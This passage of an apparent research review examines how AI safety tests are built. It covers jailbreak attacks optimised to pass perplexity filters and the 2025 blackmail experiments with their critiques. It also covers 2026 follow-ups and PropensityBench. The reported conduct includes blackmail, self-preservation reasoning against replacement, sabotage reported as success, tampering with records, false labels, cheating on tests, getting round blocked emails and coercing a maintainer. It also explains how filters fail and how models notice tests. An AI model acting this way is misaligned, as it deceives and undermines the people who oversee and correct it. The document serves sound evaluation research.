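If "traffic" occurs a million times and "light" follows it 50,000 times, the probability of "light" after "traffic" is 0.05. The method adds one to each bigram's count, so a word that never follows "traffic" gets a probability of about one in a million instead of zero.

The filter computes perplexity over a moving window of eight tokens, which contains seven bigrams, and rejects a text if any window exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. The threshold is very lenient, because the filter uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave every next token equal probability would have a perplexity of only 32,000. Even so, if one message in 10,000 were an attack, such a filter would block about ten ordinary messages for each attack.

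An attack counts in this threat model only if its text passes the filter. Boreiko and colleagues optimised five published attacks under that limit. They tested the attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. GCG is the method Zou and colleagues used to produce the suffixes in the 2023 tests. The table gives the average share of requests that succeeded.

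| Attack | No filter | Optimised to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last three attacks aim for fluent text even without a filter, and they were the weakest in both columns. When Boreiko and colleagues applied the filter only to finished PRS and GCG strings, success fell to roughly zero. A tester who searched freely and then discarded the gibberish would have concluded that the models were safe from both attacks. Searching with the filter in place showed that most of the successes had close substitutes that passed it, so in these tests the attacks mostly did not depend on unreadable text.

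A bigram filter checks only neighbouring tokens, so a text can pass it and still make no sense to a person. The experiment therefore shows that the attack could succeed without extremely improbable text, but not that a clear English sentence would have worked as well. PRS also places each request inside a fixed template, which may account for part of its success.

The filter's effect also varied between models. On Llama2-7b, it reduced PRS's success rate from 82% to 63%. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding 25% on the same model. A strict filter can hurt even the strongest of these attacks, but it also blocks one ordinary text in twenty. On the newer Llama3.1-8b, the lenient filter made almost no difference (97% without it, 96% with it). Even without a filter, the strings PRS found on this model had a fairly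 natural mix of bigrams. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta, the model's developer, may have trained it to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more ordinary text.

The large difference between these results and those of 2023 seems to come more from better attacks than from the change of filter. On Llama2-7b and a subset of 50 requests, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both the bigram filter and a windowed filter like that of Jain and colleagues, though attacking the windowed filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter gives a false sense of security if its strength comes from increasing the computation attacks need. Jain and colleagues would accept part of this description, since they value any defence that greatly increases that computation. But a 4.5-fold increase is unlikely to deter anyone who can already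 run the attack.

The false alarms of the bigram filter also fall unevenly. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into other languages and counted how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

The counts come from a collection that is officially English-only, and by its standard most of the Finnish requests are less natural than 99.9% of text. The Chinese result is surprising, and may arise because the tokeniser breaks unfamiliar characters into small pieces that recur in the same order. Ordinary messages can be improbable for other reasons too, as the pasted crash log shows. The 99.9% figure holds only for text similar to that used to set the threshold.

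### Fluent attacks and newer models

Boreiko and colleagues also tested their strings on GPT models and stronger open models, and report that success rates stayed high on most of them, regardless of how strict the filter was during the search. Most tests from 2026 concern attacks that are fluent from the start. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of such attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 had succeeded. The audit treats this as a failure of deployment, because the filter's designers had said it would not catch prompts written by people.

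In *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of a fluent attack by only 2 to 8 percentage points on five open models. On one of them, a small version of the 2026 model Gemma 4, the rate fell from 76% to 72%. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) reports that a filter set to block 1% of real user prompts caught every attack from a search without a model of language, but missed a third of the attacks from a search with one.

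Sometimes an attack looks more natural than the material around it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined adversarial documents planted in a collection that a language model consults before answering. It used AUC to measure how well perplexity separates planted documents from genuine ones. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

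| Collection | AUC |
|---|---|
| Open-domain questions (NQ) | 0.548 |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.760 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 0.197 |

In the finance collection, the genuine document would have the higher perplexity in about 80% of pairs of one genuine and one planted document. Average perplexity was 20.1 for genuine documents and 11.4 for planted ones. A filter that rejects high-perplexity documents would miss every planted document there, and one that rejects low-perplexity documents would remove reliable sources.

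### How models process unreadable text

If unreadability is mostly not what makes these strings work, they may contain something models can use that people don't see. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract meaning from text that looks like noise. They searched for scrambled versions of ordinary passages that two small models could turn back into the originals. Then they gave the scrambled passages to other models, with questions in plain English.

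One test used facts about invented things, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other used 100 simple mathematical word problems. For comparison, Duan and colleagues also shuffled the original words and inserted special characters, without any optimisation. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the five models not used in the search.

| Passage | Invented facts | Word problems |
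|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled, with special characters | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Optimised unreadable version | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The models therefore kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the word problems. GPT-4o, the most capable of them, answered 88% and 53% correctly. The unreadable passages still contain many words from the originals, and the models can do much of the task by picking out keywords. On the invented facts, they kept more than half their normal accuracy when the original words were simply shuffled. Their accuracy was higher on the optimised passages, but it dropped significantly when Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search. The models seem to be recovering meaning from very noisy text rather than reading a secret language.

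Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, each paired with its normal answer. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after this training, 0.760 after training on readable instructions, and 0.631 after training with the instructions left blank. For this model, unreadable instructions therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement over blank ones that readable instructions gave.

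Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied which parts of an unreadable prompt matter. They optimised strings to make a model continue as it would after some natural sentence, so these strings, like those of Duan and colleagues, were not attacks. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's continuations changed. One token, often punctuation, usually had far more influence than the rest. In one example, removing the final full stop changed the output by 16.2 on their scale, while no other token reached 3. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. Most tokens in the optimised strings were rarer in the training data than those in the original sentences, perhaps because a model has learned less about rare tokens and they give the optimiser a stronger signal.

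Melamed and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that separated optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few of the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They expected the optimised prompts to depend on those numbers more than natural prompts do, so they set the numbers to zero and compared the outputs. In most layers, the damage was about the same for both kinds of prompt, so the optimised prompts were not alone in relying on those numbers. Similarly, PRS did not depend on the rare bigrams that made it detectable.

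Neither study shows whether an adversarial suffix means anything to a model. Duan and colleagues built their strings to preserve a message, whereas an attacker optimises a suffix only for its effect on the reply. But the results undermine the assumption that text meaningless to a person is also meaningless to the model. A failure caused by gibberish may have the same internal cause as one caused by a readable sentence, and a tester who discards it without examining it will not learn whether it does.

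### Fluency terms inside red-teaming objectives

Some automated red-teaming methods build fluency into the search. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, looked for six-token prompts that make a model give unsafe replies. During the search, each position holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which nobody could type. At the end, the method keeps the token with the most weight. To make the prompts more sensible, Wichers and colleagues added a realism loss. If $q_i(v)$ is the weight of token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_i(v)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model gives that token after the earlier ones, the loss amounts to

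$$L_{\text{real}} = -\sum_i \sum_v q_i(v) \log p_i(v).$$

Once each position has settled on a single token, the realism loss equals the prompt's length times the logarithm of its perplexity. It is therefore a smooth perplexity penalty that an optimiser can follow.

| | Without realism loss | With realism loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 33% | 86% |
| Log perplexity of prompts | 11.2 | 7.9 |
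| Coherence, from 1 to 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 72,000 to about 2,800. Human-written prompts for the same purpose had a log perplexity of 4.6, or a perplexity of about 96. The realism loss made the prompts less strange but not realistic, and many still contained repeated words or words run together.

Penalties rarely make a search more successful, but Wichers and colleagues think the realism loss helped by making the prompts more varied. It also made them more toxic, and their classifier tends to rate a reply as less safe when the prompt is toxic. When the classifier saw only the reply, the unsafe share still rose from 12% to 62%. However, only the search without the realism loss could use German words. In a fairer comparison, where both searches could use them, the share rose from 12% to 44%.

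A method can also produce coherent prompts but few distinct, successful attacks. Wichers and colleagues compared their prompts with those of an earlier method, which trains a language model by trial and error to write attacks. The earlier method's prompts received a perfect 5 for coherence, but only 11% were both distinct from one another and successful.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses two fluency terms. One lowers the reward when the attacking model's prompts become much more probable under that model than under an unmodified reference model, which discourages it from departing from ordinary language. The other uses a classifier's gibberish score. Earlier work subtracted this score from the reward with a fixed weight. DiveR-CT sets a limit on the average score and adjusts the weight during the search, raising it when the average exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.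 Because the limit applies to the average, an individual prompt can still be gibberish.

The limit made little measurable difference. With it, 68.6% of prompts succeeded, compared with 68.1% when the method rewarded fluency without a limit. Scores for variety in wording were 0.834 with the limit and 0.811 without it, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues interpret the result as a slight advantage for the limit, but the comparison doesn't include the prompts' readability.

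### Adaptive stress testing with text

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing, the method behind the crosswalk searches, to language models. The attacker continues an ordinary conversation from Reddit, and a failure occurs when the tested model replies with unsafe text. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the attacker's contribution and $s'$ the model's reply, the reward is

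$$R = \alpha\, u(s') + \zeta\, u(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{length of } a},$$

where $u$ is a classifier's estimate of how unsafe the text is and $p$ is the probability that the tested model itself gives to the attacker's words. The last term is minus the log perplexity, weighted by $\gamma$. At the crosswalk, the likelihood term was tiny beside the penalty for finding no collision. Here Hardy and colleagues varied its weight to see what fluency costs.

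Against Llama-3.1 8B, one setting of Hardy and colleagues' attacker produced unsafe replies 39.0% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best competing method. The attacker's text had a log perplexity of 3.7, close to the 3.1 of an untrained attacker that just continued the conversation. When they gave fluency less weight, success and perplexity both rose. Yet among the prompts that any one method produced, those with lower perplexity succeeded more often. These findings are compatible because likely prompts can work best on average even if the last gains in success come from unlikely ones. The target models were all base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and lacked the safety training of a commercial chatbot, so these rates are weak evidence about such products.

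Hardy and colleagues chose likely prompts partly because such prompts should arise more often in harmless use. The tested model's own probability is a questionable measure of how often people would write a prompt. Prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe replies had a log perplexity of 4.3, higher than that of the machine-generated attacks, so the human prompts were less likely by this measure. STRIVE's likelihood scores, which came from its own traffic model, had a similar weakness.

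A second reason is that likely prompts should make better training examples. Hardy and colleagues retrained GPT-2, an old model without safety training, to avoid the replies their attacks had provoked. On one set of attacks, the average unsafe score of its replies fell from 0.160 to 0.076. They did not retrain it on unlikely prompts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that likely prompts work better.

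### Fluency terms and traffic priors

A fluency term and a traffic prior both reward what is typical of their data. A manoeuvre that is rare in recorded traffic will probably be rare on the road too, but an attacker can paste in gibberish no matter how rare it is in ordinary text.

Text also has no counterpart to the kinematic bicycle model, since a user can type any sequence of characters that the interface accepts. The only comparable limit is one the developer imposes, such as a perplexity filter in front of the model. If a product has such a filter, a tester has good reason to apply the same limit during the search, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Applying the limit to a product without a filter excludes attacks that would work on it.

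## Contrived prompts and the dispute over the blackmail experiments

A contrived prompt is a readable prompt whose situation or wording seems arranged to produce the failure. People who call a prompt contrived may mean that the situation is improbable, that the wording hints at the misconduct, or that the test has removed the alternatives. All three complaints apply to the night-shift pharmacist's message. So many mishaps seldom happen together, the letter suspending the usual rules hints at what the model is supposed to do, and the mishaps leave nobody else to ask.

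Fluency filters don't detect contrived prompts, because ordinary sentences can describe an improbable situation. Leading wording can even lower perplexity by making the text that follows easier to predict. A filter on the text also doesn't examine how the simulated tools and people respond, which often determines whether the model has any alternatives.

### The 2025 blackmail study

The best-known dispute about contrived prompts concerns a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. The term covers harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent that can use tools and act without approval at each step. In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a fictional company's email. It learns from the emails that the chief technology officer is about to shut it down and replace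 it, and that he is having an affair. Nobody else who could stop the shutdown is available in time.

*AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations*, an essay on safety tests, quotes the instructions that tell the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". It also quotes the scenario's statement that the deletion "will wipe all knowledge, goals, and behaviors from the system".

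Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In some versions of the scenario, the model had a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. Other versions kept only the threat of replacement, and models still attempted blackmail. Blackmail became rare when the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat. Discovering an affair therefore does not explain the blackmail by itself, but the controls do not show how much the other details of the plot contributed.

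Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The model had to choose between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer more options. Anthropic also noted that putting so many important facts together might have prompted the model to use them all, just as a reader expects a gun on the wall in the first act of a play to go off later. The company said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

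### Hubinger's defence and the missing threat model

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts that the scenario combines events unnaturally and was deliberately designed to rule out compromises. He defends the study as an existence proof. He argues that Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in strange situations, so a single scenario in which one does shows that the training has failed to generalise. He distinguishes this from a jailbreak because nothing in the prompt asks for blackmail.

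A common objection is that the model was only continuing a story in the way the story implied. Hubinger thinks this is probably a large part of the explanation, but he does not think it excuses the behavior. A language model always produces text that fits its context, and a developer does not want a model to blackmail people whenever the context resembles fiction. He describes the work as an early step in a search that gradually narrows the gap between fictional scenarios that produce misconduct and realistic ones that do not, working from both sides.

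The critic he was answering, a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist, objects mainly to the lack of a threat model, and less to the lack of realism. A threat model here would describe a real situation and explain why the language model would be given similar text, respond as it did in the test, and cause harm by doing so. Nostalgebraist finds the scenario so bizarre that it is hard to say what its real counterpart would be, or whether the language model's behaviour would be wrong there.

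The critic, nostalgebraist, also argues that Claude readily adopts whatever role its context suggests. When nostalgebraist replaced "Claude" with "Clonge" throughout a standard set of instructions, the model claimed that Anthropic had given it that name. This makes it less surprising that a model would play a cornered AI in a thriller-like scenario.

Other participants in the debate compared the scenario to a trolley problem, a thought experiment built to make a forbidden act look justified, and pointed out that many people would also choose blackmail. Hubinger replied that in the versions without a conflict of goals, the model had nothing to protect but itself, and that a developer should not want an AI system to act on self-preservation. This answers the charge that the model was serving a higher purpose. The reply does not include the threat model that nostalgebraist asks for, which would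 explain how a gap in the training would lead to harm in use. Hubinger's existence proof does not require one, because Hubinger claims only that the gap exists.

### What happened when testers removed the cues

Nostalgebraist also rewrote the scenario to make it more like real use and ran three variants on Claude Opus 4, with ten samples of each. In the new version, the company was switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, as a real customer might. The staff behaved more professionally, and the timetable was no longer rushed. Nostalgebraist changed the surname of the officer's lover because Claude had often guessed that she was related to the chief executive, which made the situation look more suspicious. One variant left out the affair.

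Blackmail almost disappeared, occurring in one of 30 samples. In only about half the samples, though, did the model accept the change without trying to subvert it. In others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons to delay the switch. In its written reasoning, the model usually treated the switch as its own death. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result because the situation was easier to imagine in practice.

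Then nostalgebraist took one of the variants and deleted the instruction to analyse the situation and its implications for the model's goals. None of ten new samples contained the self-preservation reasoning. The model either did nothing or tried to help the change succeed, sometimes by emailing someone with its concerns. If half of such runs still contained that reasoning, all ten would lack it only about once in a thousand tries, so the instruction almost certainly mattered. Ten samples cannot rule out a much lower rate, such as one run in ten.

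Deleting the same instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail, as an earlier report had also found. In the rewritten variant, however, the instruction seems to have been necessary for self-preservation reasoning. Plausibly, the original contains several cues, any of which may be enough, and the rewriting removed most of the cues other than the instruction. The informal test gave no blackmail rate for the original without the instruction, so it cannot show whether the deletion made blackmail less common.

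The deletion test supports the complaint about leading wording in the rewritten variant, but not the stronger claim that one sentence explains the 2025 results. The sentence also looks harmless on its own, and a company could easily add something similar to an agent's instructions to make it take more initiative. The cue would then appear in deployment.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested another kind of cue, a stated goal, by rerunning the blackmail scenario on a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs with no stated goal and in 23 of 60 when instructed to put results ahead of ethics. With three other goals, it blackmailed in 19 of 180 runs, a lower share than with no goal. When the sentence about results and ethics appeared as a background fact about Alex instead of an instruction, the count was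 14 of 60. For this model, the large increase came only when the goal disparaged ethics and was given as an instruction, which is close to asking for misconduct.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied such cues across 400 scenarios to test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the model's users want. They could give an agent a long-term goal, such as preserving itself, and separately add hints about how to pursue it. Adding a goal raised scheming sharply in all five agents tested. With a goal and a light hint, Qwen models schemed almost every time, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed guidance to reach similar rates. Some agents schemed even with no goal, hint or pressure. However, *SchemeArena* includes only scenarios in which at least one of four models schemed during construction, so the rates do not describe ordinary agent tasks.

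### Four further failures in 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed up the blackmail study with newer models. An AI auditor called Petri played the people and simulated the tools, and the researchers read the transcripts. They describe four failures:

- **Covert sabotage:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that it believed would stop a model from being able to withdraw consent. It replaced a file needed for the experiment with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.
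- **Assisting fraud:** GPT-5.5, working on a startup founder's laptop, sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It later removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder.
- **Motivated mislabelling:** Claude models, asked to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, gave false labels to protect refusals they approved of.
- **Coaching a whistleblower:** Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result. After the system blocked its own emails to outsiders, it gave evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

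In these cases, nobody threatens to delete the model, and it can refuse openly. The model also discovers the conflict gradually, through files and messages, while doing work that companies already give to agents. In the fraud case, the user asks for the harmful acts, so the model fails by being too obedient, unlike in the blackmail experiments.

The scenarios still contain strong cues. Gemini finds messages in which it has supposedly objected to the experiment twice and lost permission to post in the discussion. Claude Opus 4.5's instructions include "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and the history it is given includes earlier cases in which raising concerns worked. Lynch and colleagues did forbid the auditor to suggest disclosure outside the company, to avoid leading the model. Opus 4.5 had disclosed more often in versions with a more active human go-between.

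For three of the scenarios, they ran each model 20 times. The table adds up their counts across models.

| Scenario and act counted | All runs | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent: covert sabotage | 12 of 240 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 |
| Startup founder: tampering with records | 119 of 260 | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 |
| Safety result: leaking directly to outsiders | 9 of 260 | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 |

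These averages hide large differences in behaviour. In the fraud scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never tampered with the records, while Grok 4.3 did so in 19 runs. In the sabotage scenario, many models, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs, interfered without permission but told the team. The leaking figure excludes coaching, which Lynch and colleagues could not score reliably by machine, so it does not measure how often the behaviour in their main example occurs.

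They also warn against ranking models by these rates. They refined each scenario against a few models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for the version that would make it fail. Even without that bias, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

For their main examples, the researchers chose transcripts in which the model did not remark that it might be in a test, though it may still have suspected one. They also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against misconduct in the original blackmail tests, but the newer failures still occurred in Claude models. This is some evidence that fixing a model's behaviour in one contrived scenario can leave related problems elsewhere.

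### Giving the model a way to decline

The mislabelling experiment isolates the effects of cues and closed-off alternatives better than the long simulations do, because each judgement takes only one reply. Lynch and colleagues used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt told the judging model that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

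Under that prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. The rate fell to 3.3% when the stated consequence was instead training against transcripts labelled "compliant". The transcripts and the correct answer were the same, so the stated consequence caused most of the errors. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7% with the same change, and was 27.8% when the prompt did not mention a consequence.

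These prompts required a judge to give one of two labels. A judge could refuse only by breaking the format, so Lynch and colleagues added a third label for declining the task. The table shows the share of wrong labels under the original threat.

| Judge | Two labels | With a label for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |

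Most of the false labels disappeared once the judge could decline to answer, so a test with only two labels would have greatly overestimated how readily the models lie. The remaining false labels are harder to dismiss as contrived, because the judge could have declined and usually did. Their rate also fell to 3.3% or less when the threat was reversed.

Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels also fell, from 85.6% to 6.7%, under a stricter definition of compliance, which stated that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance. Some of the original errors may have come from an ambiguous question. The transcripts all involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the much lower rates for other developers' models (such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5) do not show that those models would be honest about conflicts involving values they tend to defend.

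### PropensityBench: the safe tool always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately prevents an agent from completing its task safely. The benchmark gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, both presented as able to complete the task. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tasks cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the ability of AI systems to copy or extend themselves, but the tools are simulated and have no real effects.

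Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so changing the request won't help. It has up to 12 turns, after which a message puts it under more pressure, for example through a closer deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace the agent. The 12 messages grow more intense, and later ones come from more senior people. If the agent gives up at any stage, it receives the next message. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or has been through all the messages.

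The table shows how often models used the harmful tool. In the last column, the tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it are the same.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
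| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All these models are now old, but the design still matters. When Sehwag and colleagues asked each model directly whether it was allowed to use the harmful tool, the answer was "no" more than 99% of the time on average. Misunderstanding the rule therefore explains few of the failures.

The rise from the first column to the second may reflect pressure, repetition, or both. A run without pressure has one round, while a run with pressure has up to 13, and a single harmful call in any round counts as a failure. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using the harmful tool in each round, about 47% of its runs would include such a call within 13 rounds, almost exactly the observed rate. This does not prove that pressure had no effect on GPT-4o, because the rounds are not independent: the model's context includes the earlier ones. For Gemini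 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives only 39%, about half the observed rate, so repetition alone does not explain its results well.

A cue such as a tool's name can also make a model look safer than it is. One harmful tool's name openly described forcing a privilege escalation to reach some logs, and Sehwag and colleagues renamed it as a mode for direct log access. Across all tasks, such changes raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Real tools seldom have names that describe a policy violation, so the less alarming names are more realistic in this respect.

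### Whether the pressure is artificial

The objection to PropensityBench is that an agent cannot complete the task without using a forbidden, harmful tool. The safe tool never starts working again, the harmful one stays available, and an agent that stops receives another demand. Real employees can usually wait for a repair or ask a colleague. The failures are avoidable in the sense used for driving tests, because the agent can go through all 13 rounds without using the harmful tool. But it has to decline every time, since a single use counts as a failure.

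Ruan, Nair and colleagues took the opposite approach and required every task to be achievable without misconduct, so that an impossible task could not explain the scheming. This is hard to guarantee. When people rated 40 of the scenarios from 1 to 4, solvability averaged only 2.70, while the plausibility of the agent's role averaged 3.88.

However, ordinary agent work does include failing tools and repeated instructions to keep going. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* describes a popular way of running coding agents, in which a program sends the same prompt again and again until the task is done, often overnight with nobody watching. An agent in that loop may face a broken test server and have a command available that skips the tests. Its instructions come from a program rather than a board member, but they continue even after the agent gives up.

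The same essay cites an incident Anthropic reported from its internal use of Claude Opus 4.6. During a coding task, the model used a setting whose name warned that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired. This was much like choosing PropensityBench's harmful tool when it has its alarming name. The essay presents such conduct as more relevant to accidents than to models with harmful aims of their own, and does not claim that it would lead to catastrophe.

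An impossible task can look ordinary. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* gave four models a simple sorting exercise under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the exercise was impossible, the models often cheated on the tests, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to, and often acknowledged it. Programmers sometimes assign tasks with contradictory requirements by mistake, so this situation is easier to imagine in real use than the blackmail scenario, which combines an executive's affair with the model's imminent deletion.

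Coercion by an agent has also occurred outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Unlike the scenario in the blackmail study, the incident involved no secret affair or threat of shutdown. It makes the study's general kind of misconduct more credible, but it is weak evidence about how often the studied models would behave that way.

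PropensityBench's most extreme pressure messages, which warn of near-total losses and set deadlines of less than an hour, are probably artificial. But many failures came long before those messages. Among runs that ended in failure, models used the harmful tool at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.1. To make the test more ordinary, a tester could stop after the first few messages and have the safe tool start working again after a random number of errors. An agent that kept trying, or reported the fault and waited, would then sometimes finish the task.

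## Measuring whether a test looks like real use

Suppose a tester asks a language model to falsify an invoice, and the model refuses after writing that the company's address does not exist and that this is probably a test. The refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do with a real invoice. Most realism constraints aim to remove failures that don't matter, but an unrealistic test can also hide important ones. A model that recognizes it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in use.

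An unrealistic test can also produce failures that would not occur in real use. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes models that tried to report their employer's "wrongdoing" even when it was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that models respond partly to narrative patterns, a possibility the blackmail study also raised.

Researchers call a model's awareness of being tested verbalised if it appears in the model's written reasoning, and unverbalised otherwise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the rate at which models spontaneously remark on being tested as a lower bound on awareness. They treat a model's ability to identify the test when asked as closer to an upper bound, since a model told to look for a test may notice flaws it would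 otherwise ignore.

### Petri and its realism classifier

Petri, the tool used for the sabotage and fraud scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, uses language models to search for failures. A researcher writes a seed instruction that briefly describes the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model plays the user, writes the system prompt (the tested model's standing instructions) and invents the results of any tools the tested model uses. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model scores the finished transcripts, by default on 36 dimensions such as deceiving the user.

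The auditor has to invent the whole setting. Early versions asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial scenarios and gave the tested model tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents". Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions but still described the tools' realism as imperfect.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a realism classifier, another language model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it is too implausible. The classifier imposes a hard limit during the search, much as AdvSim does by replacing an infeasible path with a feasible one. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding concrete background and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious.

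Anthropic tested both changes on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the median relative drop in verbalised awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone and 47.3% with both. If the two effects were independent, the combined drop would be about 51%, so the changes seem to have removed mostly different clues. Anthropic expected unverbalised awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

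Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities now came later and amid more routine material, and some models missed them. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model never faced the choice, rather than that it behaved better.

The classifier cannot remove every clue, because some belong to the behaviour under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, separates awareness of being tested caused by the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from awareness caused by the task, such as an invitation to sabotage research. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI isolated the environment by taking ordinary tasks from its own use of a coding agent and rerunning them in a simulated setting built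 on Petri. Three Claude models could not reliably tell the reruns from the original sessions, but when asked, they could still tell tests of misconduct from ordinary use.

### How to compute realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned such comparisons into a score for each audit. They show a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from deployment, and tell it that one is a test. The judge ranks them by realism. If $e$ is the audit transcript and $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the real ones, the realism win rate is

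$$W(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge ranks } e \text{ as more realistic than } d_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An audit that beats 8 of 25 real transcripts scores 32%. A set of audits that the judge cannot tell from the real transcripts should average about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues preferred paired comparisons to asking a judge to rate a single transcript's realism from 0 to 10. Those ratings clustered around a few values, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. In a paired comparison, the judge has to pick the transcript that looks more like a test, even if it would label both as tests.

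The score depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. One set contained 25 coding sessions from the first author's own work. The other contained 10 coding sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models, of which ten were harmful requests and ten came from people in vulnerable or unusual situations. Without this second set, a judge could score well by labelling the higher-stakes transcript as the test.

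### Coding tasks with an impossible test

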